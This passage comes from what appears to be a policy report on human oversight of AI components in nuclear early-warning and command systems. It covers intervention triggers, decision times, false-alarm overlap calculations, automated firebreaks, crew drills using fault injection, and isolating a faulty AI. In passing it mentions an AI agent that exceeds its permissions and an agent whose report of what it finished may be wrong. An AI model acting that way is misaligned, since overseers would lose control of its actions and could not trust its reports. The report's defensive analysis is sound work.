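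The instruction also shows why one criterion will not fit every use. Theatre commanders have chosen fast warnings and accept more false ones, since troops who take shelter unnecessarily lose little. Strategic warning puts avoiding false alarms ahead of speed. An AI program that used the same satellite data for both theatre and strategic warning would need a different threshold for each.

Hayes objects to how often the document requires "unambiguous" information, an expectation he considers often misleading "if not delusional". His objection is reasonable, although the document also acknowledges that crews can never eliminate anomalous reports. A criterion for intervention has to start from the assumption that some of these reports will occur.

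### Which signs should trigger it

The best trigger for human intervention is disagreement between sources that do not share equipment or software. American warning satellites have been useful mainly as a check on other sources. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write in *False Alarm, Nuclear Danger* that the satellites' most important function had been to assure policymakers that nobody had launched missiles. They contrast this with 25 January 1995, when Russian radars of limited resolution detected a research rocket rising from an island off Norway. On the radars it resembled the start of an American attack, and Kimball recounts that President Boris Yeltsin reported activating his mobile nuclear command system. Satellite evidence that no other missiles were flying would have helped him greatly.

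The trigger has to specify when the second source should have detected the object, because a radar's failure to detect a missile still below its horizon does not contradict the first source's warning.

An implausible pattern, such as Petrov's five missiles, is quicker to notice and needs no second sensor. But calling it implausible relies on a guess about the enemy's plans, so it is a good reason to start a check but not to dismiss a warning. Unfamiliar input is an even weaker reason to intervene. A crisis would produce so much of it that if the crew had to switch the AI component off each time, they would be without it for most of the crisis. The sensible response is to stop counting the AI's output as evidence by itself.

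An unexplained change is easy to spot, even without knowing how the program works. If the display goes from two missiles to 200 in eighteen seconds and the sensors have reported nothing new, the crew should ask why. This trigger would have caught the failure of June 1980, but it would miss a program that made the same mistake consistently.

The last kind of trigger is a missing data source. A program that fuses data may keep showing a confident picture after losing one of its inputs, so the crew needs to see which inputs it is using. STRATCOM's instruction already colour-codes sensor coverage. A type of sensor is rated green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25 per cent, and red below that. Showing the same colours beside an AI display would let an officer see at a glance whether it was still using radar data.

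In a nuclear crisis, however, crews may take a missing source as evidence of attack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*, draw on the work of Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading critic of nuclear command procedures. According to Blair, NORAD worried that an inexplicable sensor outage might be the work of saboteurs, so it treated an outage during a crisis as a positive sign of attack. He also wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence.

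Under those two practices together, a software fault that silenced a radar feed while intelligence reports were alarming could have produced a high-confidence warning without any sensor detecting a missile. Blair was describing the Cold War, and outsiders do not know whether either practice survives. Russian procedures were worryingly similar. Barrett and colleagues quote an account of Russian doctrine under which an attack on key parts of the warning system could justify considering a first strike. A criterion for AI should forbid counting an outage as evidence of attack until engineers have at least checked whether the AI or its connections caused it. The crew would still have to report the outage, because it could be sabotage.

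### Two hundred missiles and an empty radar

The table applies the five parts to an invented case in which an AI display shows 200 land-based missiles crossing the Arctic while the radars show none. The table is not official procedure, and its times are guesses that a real command would have to test.

| Part of the criterion | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Trigger | One minute after the AI's own tracks should have come into view, two working radars still show no missiles. |
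| Who decides | The missile-warning director on duty. If the director does not answer within 20 seconds, the deputy at the backup post decides. |
| Time limit | Two minutes from the trigger. |
| Required at once | Tell every post that the AI display is in dispute. Ask the satellite and radar crews to read out what their own sensors show. |
| Permitted | Take the AI display off the conference, switch to the separate sensor displays, and let crews begin reversible steps to protect their forces. |
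| Forbidden | Reporting high confidence on the strength of the AI display, or hiding any raw sensor data. |
| Default if doubt remains | Report a possible attack as unconfirmed, state which sensors agree and which do not, continue reversible steps only, and check again every minute. |

The director in this example has to decide only whether the AI display counts as evidence. That is easier than declaring that there is no attack, and he can do it in two minutes. If the satellite crew reports no heat from rocket engines either, the conference can end quickly. If the crew reports 200 plumes, the AI was probably right and the radars have a fault or an enemy is jamming them, in which case the rule has caused a two-minute delay.

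This case is also an easy one, because two hundred missiles would be hard for a working radar to miss. If the AI had shown a single missile on a low path from the south, where the United States has closed radars, the trigger might never have applied, and the crew would have needed a different rule for warnings that only one type of sensor can detect.

### Reversible and irreversible steps

The default in the table depends on Brown's distinction between reversible and irreversible steps. Starting a bomber's engines is reversible because crews can shut them down, while launching a ballistic missile is irreversible because nobody can recall it. A commander should have more evidence before ordering a step that would take more evidence to justify in hindsight.

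Many steps fall between an engine start and a launch. Bombers that take off can return, but fewer are ready for a real attack while they refuel. Moving a president to an aircraft is also reversible, but it may interrupt a conversation before someone can explain that the warning was false. An adversary can see some of these measures and may respond by raising its own alert. The false warning may then have helped create a real threat, which the first country's AI may report as further evidence of an attack.

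Yeltsin's activation of his command system in 1995 was a large step, although it was reversible and Russia reversed it. Barrett and colleagues treat the episode as roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference, the top American level, which no warning is known to have reached.

A workable scheme might have three standards of evidence. A disputed AI warning would be enough for quiet steps such as calling crews to their aircraft. Steps visible to an adversary would need a detection from at least one sensor whose data had not passed through the AI. A launch order would need detections from two such sensors, with no open dispute about what they showed. Each reversible step should expire after a few minutes unless a commander renews it. In 1980 Strategic Air Command stayed on alert after the Pentagon's conference ended. With an expiry time, somebody would have had to give a reason for staying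 on alert.

Telling the president about a warning is the hardest step to classify, because no one can take back the impression it makes. But waiting for certainty could leave the president no time to respond. The best compromise is to report the warning and the dispute over it in the same sentence.

### How long there is

An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine close to the coast may take ten or less. Most of that time is unavailable for thinking, because sensors have to detect the missile, officers have to confer, and an order to retaliate takes several minutes to carry out.

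*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, compares two postures. Under "launch on warning", leaders can consider retaliating once one type of sensor detects missiles. Under "launch under attack", both satellites and radars must detect them, which rules out more false alarms but takes more time. The table gives a best guess of the minutes left for a decision, with the range in brackets. The figures come from a 1980s analysis, so they are a rough guide to today's systems.

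| Warning | Both types of sensor required | One type is enough |
|---|---|---|
| United States, intercontinental missile | 15 (8 to 22.5) | 20 (15 to 25.5) |
| United States, submarine missile | 0 (0 to 2.5) | 3 (0 to 5.5) |
| Russia, intercontinental missile | 11 (2 to 20) | 16 (9 to 23) |
| Russia, submarine missile | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) |

The two-minute check in the hypothetical case fits easily into fifteen minutes. It would take most of the three minutes available in a submarine attack, and if the best estimate of the available time is zero, there is no time for any check. The rule for submarine missiles therefore consists almost entirely of the default, which leaders have to choose in peacetime.

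Slow checking also makes it likelier that leaders face an alert that nobody has explained. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which most alarms end quickly and a few drag on. If the average is *y* minutes and leaders have *w* minutes, the chance that the alarm is still open when their time runs out is:

e^(−*w*/*y*)

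The paper's central estimate for *y*, the average time taken to resolve a false alarm, is 3.5 minutes. With fifteen minutes to decide, about 1 per cent of false alarms would still be unresolved when time ran out. With three minutes, 42 per cent would be. If officers could not work out why an AI program had raised an alarm, and the average rose to ten minutes, those figures would rise to 22 and 74 per cent.

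The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI could also give decision-makers longer to think, by processing large volumes of satellite, radar and signals intelligence faster. The extra time would help if crews used it for checking. But commanders who are used to quicker warnings may expect quicker answers, and Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that the pace of AI could reduce operators to observers of its decisions.

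### When a second alert begins before the first has ended

Another risk of a slow check is that a new alert may arrive before the first is resolved. The second alert can look like confirmation of the first, and it also divides the attention of the few people who can resolve either.

A short calculation shows how often this would happen. Suppose alerts arrive at random at a rate of *r* a year, and each stays open for a time *t*, measured in years. During any one alert, the expected number of new ones is *rt*. There are *r* alerts a year, so the number that begin while another is open is about:

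*r* × *rt* = *r*²*t*

In 1979 American posts held 78 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. If each alert had stayed open for ten minutes, the formula would give 78² × 10 ÷ 525,600, or 0.12 overlaps a year, about one every nine years. Doubling the number of alerts to 156 would quadruple the overlaps, to about one every two years, whereas doubling the time each alert stays open would only double them. The yearly count reached 255 at some point between 1977 and 1983, and at that rate there would be more than one overlap a year.

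An AI component could change both the number of alerts and the time each takes to explain. A filter that halved the alerts would cut overlaps to a quarter, but if the remaining alerts took four times as long to explain, overlaps would be as frequent as before. Very sensitive intervention triggers also add alerts about the AI itself, which overlap with the missile alerts.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that alerts arrive at random. The faulty chip of 1980 caused several within ten days, and wars produce far bigger clusters. Hayes cites a figure of six to twenty missile launches detected in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where crews operate the warning satellites, and notes that hundreds of missiles may fly in a day of war. Most of those do not threaten North America, but crews still have to sort them. Overlaps are therefore likely to cluster in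 the weeks when they would do the most harm.

The mathematician Linn Sennott worked on this problem in the 1980s. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) applied NORAD's figures to a long crisis and concluded that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about half the time. Sennott's chapter "Overlapping False Alarms" appeared in *Breakthrough*, a book of essays by American and Soviet scientists published in New York and Moscow in late 1987, according to the Foundation for Global Community. Barrett and colleagues later used her work to estimate how long alerts last.

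Ordinary numbers can produce this result. At 255 alerts a year, a thirty-day crisis would contain about 21. If each had a 3 per cent chance of lasting beyond the decision time, the chance that at least one did so would be 47 per cent. (This is an illustration, not their calculation.) A leader would still have to choose to launch, and no leader has ever done so on a false alarm. The result therefore supports shortening checks more strongly than it supports a prediction of war.

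### Borrowing a number from nuclear power

All these rules tell people what to do. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) would prefer governments to set a limit on the result, as regulators do for nuclear power stations. By 1986 the American regulator had adopted a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. The regulator uses skydiving as an example of this approach. The rule requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet, but the maker may choose a ripcord or an automatic device.

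For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year. Analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard. In their example, an AI hallucinates a threat. Backup systems may correct the error, or officers may catch it by checking the original sensor data. If both fail, the false threat shapes the recommendation to strike. Analysts would multiply the probabilities along that branch, add up the results for every kind of starting fault, and compare the total with the limit.

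Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hallucinated attack occurs once in ten years, and that the backup system, the officers and the president each fail to stop it one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million a year, which is right at the limit. But if the officers look at data from the same source as the backup system, they might miss half of the errors that it misses. The diagram would look the same, but the risk would be fifty times higher.

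The historical record is too short to show which figure is right. To show with 95 per cent confidence that accidents happen less than once in ten million years, a country would need about thirty million years without one. The past half-century without an accidental nuclear war shows, at the same confidence, only that the annual risk is below about 6 per cent. Each software update would also make the earlier record less relevant.

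Models do not settle the question either. Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of a mistaken American or Russian launch with a fault tree, which works backwards from the accident to its possible causes. Their 90 per cent range ran from 0.0002 to 0.07, a 350-fold spread, and they advised readers to give little weight to specific values. Even the low end is 2,000 times the limit that Saltini and Pan propose. Under the more hopeful assumption that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the low end is still 100 times the limit.

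Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, supports applying the method to nuclear deterrence but sees significant challenges in adapting it from engineering. Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, a serious limitation when people are two of the safeguards in the example above. They add that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but that the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

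An event tree can reveal that two safeguards depend on the same cable, whatever probabilities analysts assign to its branches. A limit would be much easier to verify if it applied to something that happens often. For example, a command could require crews to resolve 95 per cent of simulated AI disputes within two minutes, and find out in a month whether they do. A rival government could not check even this without access that nuclear states are unlikely to give.

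### Automated firebreaks

The limit could also be built into the command system itself. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He does not specify a design. One possibility is a simple rule-based gate between the warning network and the network that carries orders. The gate would reject any message from an AI component to change the alert level of nuclear forces, unless an officer had separately authorised the change.

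*Firebreaks*, a joint project of the European Leadership Network, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, uses the word "firebreak" more broadly, to mean any specific measure for preventing the worst harms of AI in nuclear operations. The partners plan to draw up a menu of such measures, try them in tabletop exercises for the American case, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether they would work there.

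Unlike an officer with a checklist, a gate works in milliseconds, does not defer to a display that presents an assessment as certain, and can be tested millions of times. It suits the case of an AI agent that exceeds its permissions, because a machine can recognise a forbidden action. Like positive and negative control, it offers no protection when a person believes a false assessment and acts on it. A gate could also block a valid order during an attack, which would undermine positive control, so somebody must be able to open it by hand. Under pressure, that person may open it for the wrong message.

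### Rules and judgement

Most disputes will reach a person even with a gate in place, and experts on the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 disagree about whether that person should follow a rule. According to Kimball, Petrov defied standard military protocol. The duty officer of October 1979 skipped a call that procedure seemed to require. Both men might have done worse if they had followed a fixed rule.

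People remember cases like Petrov's because they ended well. A command cannot count on having an officer like him on every shift, and when an officer at one post improvises, the other posts don't know what to expect. Fixed rules let crews practise, and they protect a captain who has to tell a general that a warning may be wrong. Their main weaknesses are that they don't cover cases nobody foresaw and that an adversary who learned them could exploit them. For example, if an AI warning is treated as disputed whenever two radars detect nothing, an attacker has a reason to blind two radars.

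Rules and judgement can be combined. A rule can make someone speak up by fixing who must declare a dispute and by when, and it can set out what nobody may do until the dispute ends. Interpreting the evidence should be left to judgement, because a rule that dictated the answer would repeat the mistake of the 1980 checklists. An attacker who blinds two radars then causes a two-minute argument among officers who can still see the satellite data, rather than an automatic dismissal.

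### Would more checking weaken deterrence?

Military planners have a serious objection to human intervention, which is that the delay could weaken deterrence. Deterrence works if an enemy expects retaliation. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, Americans feared in the 1970s that the Soviet Union could destroy their land-based missiles and command posts in a surprise attack and leave them unable to respond. Being ready to launch before the warheads arrived was meant to remove the temptation to attack. An enemy might be tempted again if it knew that American officers would spend the first minutes debating whether to trust their software.

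The strength of this argument depends on which forces would survive an attack. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea that an attacker would struggle to find, so it can retaliate without launching its silo missiles within minutes. A two-minute dispute over an AI display would do little harm, particularly if bomber crews are starting their engines in the meantime. Blair and other insiders also argued for decades that keeping the silo missiles ready for immediate launch was itself dangerous, because a failure in the warning system could set them off (National Security Archive, 2019).

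The War on the Rocks essay goes further and proposes replacing prompt launch with "decide under attack", a posture in which leaders retaliate deliberately, on evidence that an attack has taken place. The United States has sensors that could supply some of that evidence. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction requires crews to assess every nuclear detonation individually, however many have already occurred. The posture is attractive as a default for unresolved AI warnings because no detonation would follow a false alarm. In a real attack, however, the president might lose the silo missiles, and perhaps his own life, before deciding. People who think the silo missiles deter mainly because they can be launched quickly will not accept that risk.

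The objection is stronger for countries with fewer weapons that would survive a first strike. The Pentagon assessed in December 2025 that China has warning radars and satellites to enable a counterstrike before an enemy's first strike detonates. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* finds Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensors and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. It warns that both could undermine two-sensor confirmation. A government in that position may see AI as a way to shorten the check, and may suspect that an American proposal to lengthen it is a trick.

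Some measures would give officers more time to check a warning without asking anyone to respond more slowly. Barrett and colleagues modelled moving missile submarines far enough from the other side's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the model, the median yearly risk of a mistaken launch fell from 0.009 to 0.005 if one country did this and to 0.003 if both did. The absolute figures are as doubtful as the rest of the model's output. It is easier to believe that the risk would fall, because the move would give an officer extra minutes to check a disputed display, which no intervention criterion can do.

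## How are crews trained, and how could they drill for AI failures?

Extra minutes help only crews that have practised using them. American nuclear crews train constantly, but the air force's published rules for its missile crews are about carrying out a valid order quickly and correctly. Spotting a false warning is other people's job and takes a different skill.

### A hundred days, then sixteen hours a quarter

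Missile officers begin with a course at Vandenberg in California. The U.S. Air Force's undated *532d Training Squadron Student Welcome Packet* describes 100 days of classes, simulator sessions and tests for about 350 students a year, in groups of three to twelve.

To stay qualified, officers had to spend at least 16 hours in a simulator every quarter, up from 12, under changes in Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Training and Certification* (2025). At least eight of those hours had to follow standard, realistic scripts, which training staff wrote with tactics and intelligence officers. Anyone who fell short went into "No-Go status" unless the squadron commander waived the requirement. The changes took effect on 2 December 2025 for one year, so by now they have lapsed unless the command has renewed or replaced them.

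Crews also had classroom training at least twice a quarter, with a test within 24 hours. The tests were normally open-book, and staff recorded the results anonymously to spot trends. Under the guidance, units could ask headquarters in writing to clarify a rule but were to "avoid 'what if' scenarios". What to do when an AI maintenance tool contradicts the gauges is a "what if" question, so an officer would have had to raise it in the classroom, where the same guidance encouraged discussion of the "why" and "how" behind procedures.

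Evaluators grade crews in the simulator under rules set out in Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Standardization and Evaluation* (2024). An officer who adds or skips steps when responding to an emergency action message can get a reduced grade. One who follows the wrong procedure or does not analyse a problem can fail. More senior evaluators also test the evaluators and suspend any who overlook serious errors. In August, Air Force Global Strike Command (2026) issued a separate manual for the crews of the aircraft that can launch silo missiles. It covers certification in emergency procedures and in controlling launch codes.

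This training suits the job because a missile crew is at the end of the chain of command and cannot tell whether the warning behind an order was real.

### Two officers, one screen

Two other safeguards apply to the people themselves. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch codes, and each person must know the task well enough to notice a mistake or sabotage by the other. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, commanders and medical staff screen people before they start nuclear duties, keep watching for problems such as illness, heavy drinking or debt, and can remove someone from duty.

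Both safeguards protect against a person who is careless, unfit or disloyal. They protect much less against a wrong AI output, because two healthy and loyal officers who read the same display will probably reach the same conclusion. The second officer adds protection only by using a different source of information. In a warning crew, one officer could work from the AI display and the other from the separate sensor data, and each could write down an assessment before they talk.

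### Warning centres and command posts

The missile-crew rules exclude the Space Force, whose crews operate the warning satellites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) sets broader duties for the warning system and the command centres. Commands must exercise the nuclear command system frequently, under the most realistic conditions possible. STRATCOM must test the warning system from end to end every year and report the results within 90 days. Engineers also help write new training scenarios for the National Military Command Center.

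The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2014) likewise describes exercises and assessments as critical to keeping people competent. Both documents are old, and current practice may differ, but they show that there are regular occasions when someone could introduce an AI fault as a drill. End-to-end tests normally check whether a real signal gets through, and testers could also use them to see how far a false signal travels.

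### What SI 526-01 counts

STRATCOM quantifies crew performance when it tests nuclear weapon systems. Its partly redacted instruction on such tests from June 2020, examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), defines the reliability of command and control procedures as the probability that crews "will receive a valid Emergency Action Message" and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. This covers every step from the sending of the message to the release of the weapon, including decoding the message, authenticating it and unlocking the weapon. Where possible, a test flight begins with an exercise message, so that it tests the crew's part as well as the missile.

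The instruction also sets grades for communications. In exercises called Giant Ball, crews check the radio link between the airborne launch control system and the missile silos. The link is rated green if it worked at least 99 per cent of the time over the past year and red if it worked less than 96 per cent of the time.

Crew scores are secret. STRATCOM also leaves them out of its estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target, which Hayes considers a serious gap. In his example, a missile that works 90 per cent of the time and a crew that receives and carries out the order 85 per cent of the time have a combined reliability of 76.5 per cent. He also doubts that peacetime scores predict much about war, citing Ashton Carter, a physicist and later defence secretary, who argued in 1987 that estimates of wartime connectivity involve too many assumptions to yield one useful number.

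For AI failures, the more important gap is that the crew measure starts with a valid order, so it cannot show how often people reject a false warning. Hayes lists AI's false positive and false negative rates, and the time people take to interact with it, among the measures that STRATCOM would need to add. The error rates would describe the software, so crews also need a score of their own, such as the probability that a crew disputes a false warning within two minutes. Other documents, public or secret, may contain such a score.

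The closest equivalent in the missile-crew rules is the lower grade for taking steps that a message does not require, which would presumably apply to a crew that acted on an invalid order. This tests negative control, but not how a warning officer would respond to a false warning of 200 missiles.

Commanders already measure how quickly crews handle real messages. They also need to score how well crews reject false warnings, because a crew that believed every message could still be very fast.

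### How a drill became an alert

Practising with false warnings can itself cause a false alarm, as happened in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. During a drill at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, phones across the state received an alert that a ballistic missile was incoming and that this was not a drill. The agency is a civil body outside NC3, but its officers had a similar job to a warning crew's, since they would receive word of a missile by telephone and have to pass it on at once.

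Oliveira (2018), in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, reconstructed the morning's events for the state of Hawaii. Just after eight, as the night shift was handing over to the day shift, a supervisor telephoned the warning room and played a recording of the message that the military's Pacific Command would send. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it used the text of a live alert, so it also included the words "This is not a drill".

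One officer later said he had heard only those words. He opened the alerting software, selected the live alert, and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt. The test alert and the live alert were in the same drop-down menu.

The officers found out within about a minute, when the alert arrived on their own phones. By 8:09 they were telling the counties that there was no missile. At 8:12 a supervisor told the officer who had sent the alert to cancel it, but he did not act, so a colleague took over his mouse. The cancellation stopped the alert from reaching more phones but did not tell people who had already received it that it was false.

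Sending a correction took much longer, because nobody had prepared one. Officials also wrongly believed they had to consult the federal emergency agency first, and their first call did not get through. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the first official denial appeared on social media after 13 minutes, and the correction went out over the alert system after 38 minutes.

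The agency had practised its checklist successfully 26 times, but this did not help it correct the false alert because the checklist had no procedure for one. The drill that morning was also designed to end at step 7 of 20, well before the steps for standing down. Some staff had already pointed out that an "all clear" message was missing. The formal review of the agency's three properly planned surprise exercises in December did not mention the gap.

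*All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018) found that other weaknesses had built up by then. The agency had begun drills before finishing its plan for a missile attack. Its software could not require a second person to approve an alert, and only some shifts required one. The software was about a month old, and many officers thought their training on it was inadequate. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony for the FCC, added that the day supervisor had thought the drill was only for the night shift. He was out of the room when it started, so nobody was supervising.

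MPR News (2018) reported the FCC's preliminary finding that the officer sent the live alert because he believed the attack was real, not because he picked the wrong menu item by accident. His account is open to some doubt, since the others all said they had clearly heard the word "exercise", and he had reason to blame the recording. If he was telling the truth, a clearer menu would not have stopped him, because he would have confirmed that he wanted to send a real alert. A second person would have stopped him, because everyone else knew it was a drill.

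### Keeping a drill inside the room

The investigators recommended these safeguards, among others:

- Staff practise on a separate computer or in a closed test system, so that a wrong click has no effect outside.
- A second authorised person approves any alert that would reach much of the population. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress in February that Hawaii had adopted this rule for tests as well as live alerts.
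- Exercise messages leave out phrases that belong to a real attack. WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reported the FCC's advice to drop "This is not a drill" from drills.
- The confirmation box names the action, for example sending a "real-world ballistic missile alert". Hara also wanted different colours for tests and live alerts.
- Nobody runs a drill during a change of shift.
- A correction is ready in advance and goes out over the same channels as the false alert.

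The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay. For a nuclear warning centre, the most important safeguard is the separate computer, because a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays in 1979. The second person would help less if the false message came from an AI program, because everyone in the room might believe it.

### A drill programme for AI failures

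A nuclear command could build drills for AI failures from training resources it already has. The missile force has simulators, scenario writers, and evaluators whose grading is also checked. Warning crews and command posts would need the same, plus a copy of their AI component that instructors can make fail on purpose, a technique engineers call fault injection.

Crews that know they are in a drill will be more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary night shift, but crews that don't know may act on what they see, as Hawaii's experience shows. The safest compromise is to tell crews clearly that they are in a simulator but never whether the AI is working. Long, uneventful sessions would make the simulator more like a real shift, but they would be dull and expensive, and commanders would be tempted to cut them.

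The cases have to include real attacks, because if every alarm in the simulator were false, a crew could get full marks by rejecting them all and would learn a dangerous habit. The table shows some invented cases in which an AI program combines satellite and radar data.

| AI display | Separate sensor data | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| 40 missiles | Satellites and radars both show about 40. | Report an attack and say which sensors agree. |
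| 40 missiles | Working satellites and radars show none. | Dispute the AI display and tell every post. |
| 40 missiles | Satellites show 40, but the radars have failed. | Report a possible attack as unconfirmed. |
| No missiles | Satellites show one, and later a radar does too. | Report the missile and stop relying on the AI. |
| No missiles | No sensor shows anything. | Carry on watching. |

The last case should make up most of the programme, since most real shifts are like that. Among the AI failures, crews should practise the fourth case most often, because it tests whether they notice what an AI filter has removed. Neither the aircraft-recognition experiments nor the Petrov-like experiment measured that.

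Instructors should time how long the crew takes to dispute a false output and how long it takes to undo the consequences. During Hawaii's false missile alert, officers disputed the message in about a minute but needed 38 minutes to undo its consequences. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command's bombers stayed on alert after NORAD had called the warning data false. A drill that ends when someone disputes the output leaves out the slower part, so drills should continue until every post has the correction and every aircraft has stood down.

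Crews also need to practise in fallback mode. In some sessions the AI would be off from the start, and in others instructors would switch it off halfway through an attack. The second is harder because the crew has to rebuild its picture of the attack from the separate displays under time pressure. If this takes six minutes and the rule for disputes allows two, commanders should know that before they rely on the option of switching the AI off. Skills fade when people no longer use them every day, so these sessions have to continue for as long as the fallback exists.

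Senior officers should take part as well, because a warning crew may correctly dispute an AI display and still fail to persuade a general who has already seen it. In some drills, the commander should hear the false assessment first and the doubts a minute later, because they would probably arrive in that order.

Afterwards the instructor replays the session. Each person should write down what they believed at each point before they see the answer, because people easily convince themselves they knew it all along. Recording results without names, as missile crews do with classroom tests, would make mistakes easier to admit. Each weakness then needs a named person to fix it by a set date. Hawaii's staff had noticed that they had no "all clear" message, but nobody had written one before the agency needed it.

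In the small Petrov-like experiment, volunteers who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake were much less likely to launch on bad advice later, which is some evidence that seeing an AI fail helps. But drills could also make crews so suspicious that they hesitate over a real attack. Instructors can detect this hesitation only by scoring crews' responses to simulated attacks as carefully as their responses to false alarms.

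### How many faults a crew has to catch

A good record in drills can mean less than it seems to. Suppose a crew misses a share *p* of AI faults, and each fault is a separate test. The chance that the crew catches *n* faults in a row is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A crew that misses 10 per cent of AI failures has a 4.7 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 29) of catching 29 in a row. If a crew does catch 29 in a row, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 10 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, the crew must catch 299 in a row. If the crew misses any, the test must include more failures to support the same conclusion.

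| To show a miss rate below | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

By the same formula, Hawaii's 26 successful practices showed only that the failure rate was below about 11 per cent. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because Oliveira found that staff had not always practised the procedure the same way.

Passing the shorter test gives only weak reassurance, because a crew that misses 5 per cent of faults still has a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault tested. Catching 29 absurd missile counts does not show that a crew would catch a plausible but false intelligence summary. Testing each of the seven kinds of AI anomaly to the 10 per cent standard would take 203 faults. Crews would also need a similar number of simulated real attacks to show that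 they do not reject accurate warnings.

Few crews could reach 29 faults alone. If warning crews trained for 16 hours a quarter in two-hour sessions, they would have 32 sessions a year. If only one session in twenty included a fault, to keep faults surprising, a crew would meet 1.6 a year and need 18 years to reach 29. More frequent faults would shorten this time, but the crew would start to expect them, and the result would be a weaker guide to how they perform on an ordinary shift.

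A command could instead combine the results of many crews. Together, a hundred crews would face 160 faults a year and reach 299 faults in less than two years. But each crew would have faced only about three, and a crew that misses half of all faults has a one in eight chance of catching three in a row. The combined result would measure the whole force, so a weak crew could go unnoticed. Combining results also means assuming that the crews' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if they all learned from the same instructors.

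Drills can therefore reveal weaknesses, but they are poor evidence that none remain. If a crew missed one fault in the first ten sessions, a commander would learn something useful straight away. Anyone who claims that crews catch 99 per cent of AI errors should also report how many faults the crews faced, and how rare and varied those faults were.

### Teaching commanders about AI

The people who receive AI assessments also need to know how such systems fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* describes a course for mid-career security professionals, supported by a grant from Carnegie Corporation of New York. Its organisers think policy debates are moving faster than the participants' direct experience of how people build, test and use AI.

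The first group in the Institute for Security and Technology's AI-nuclear policy accelerator has 26 members, chosen from over 100 applicants (*Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort*, 2026). They come from the armed forces, civilian agencies, national laboratories and elsewhere, and the institute's *2026 Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Cohort* lists a member of the Joint Staff. After the group spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area, Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* called for AI developers and nuclear policymakers to build a shared understanding of each other's fields.

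The course is for policymakers and may improve the rules that crews work under, but it is far too small to train everyone on watch. The December 2025 changes to missile-crew training and the June 2024 changes to crew evaluation do not mention AI. This is weak evidence that the armed forces as a whole don't teach the subject, since they may teach it elsewhere.

A short, general course on machine learning could make things worse by giving commanders enough confidence to stop asking questions. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than those with the least. It would be more useful to teach commanders about the system they use: which sensors feed it, what its confidence figure refers to, when engineers last changed it, and which faults crews have missed in the simulator. Instructors could then run a drill in which the display shows 40 missiles,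 and see whether the commanders ask about any of this.

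## How is a faulty AI component removed, repaired and put back?

A crew that disputes an AI display must keep watching for missiles while engineers work out what went wrong. The natural order is to isolate the component, switch to the fallback mode, warn everyone who received its output, preserve the evidence, find the cause away from the live system, retest the component and authorise its return. No nuclear-armed state is known to have published such a procedure for AI. The closest evidence comes from NORAD's repairs in 1980 and from how AI companies handled their own incidents in 2026.

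### Isolating the component

Isolating an AI component means stopping its output from reaching people and other machines, which engineers can do without switching it off. For example, they could block a missile-tracking program's output but keep sending it sensor data, so that they could watch it fail and compare it with the fallback. If an intruder may have taken over the program, or if it is an agent that is altering records, engineers also need to revoke its access.

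If engineers stop an agent halfway through a task, it may leave records partly changed. Somebody then has to compare the records with the last good copy, because the agent's report of what it finished may be wrong.

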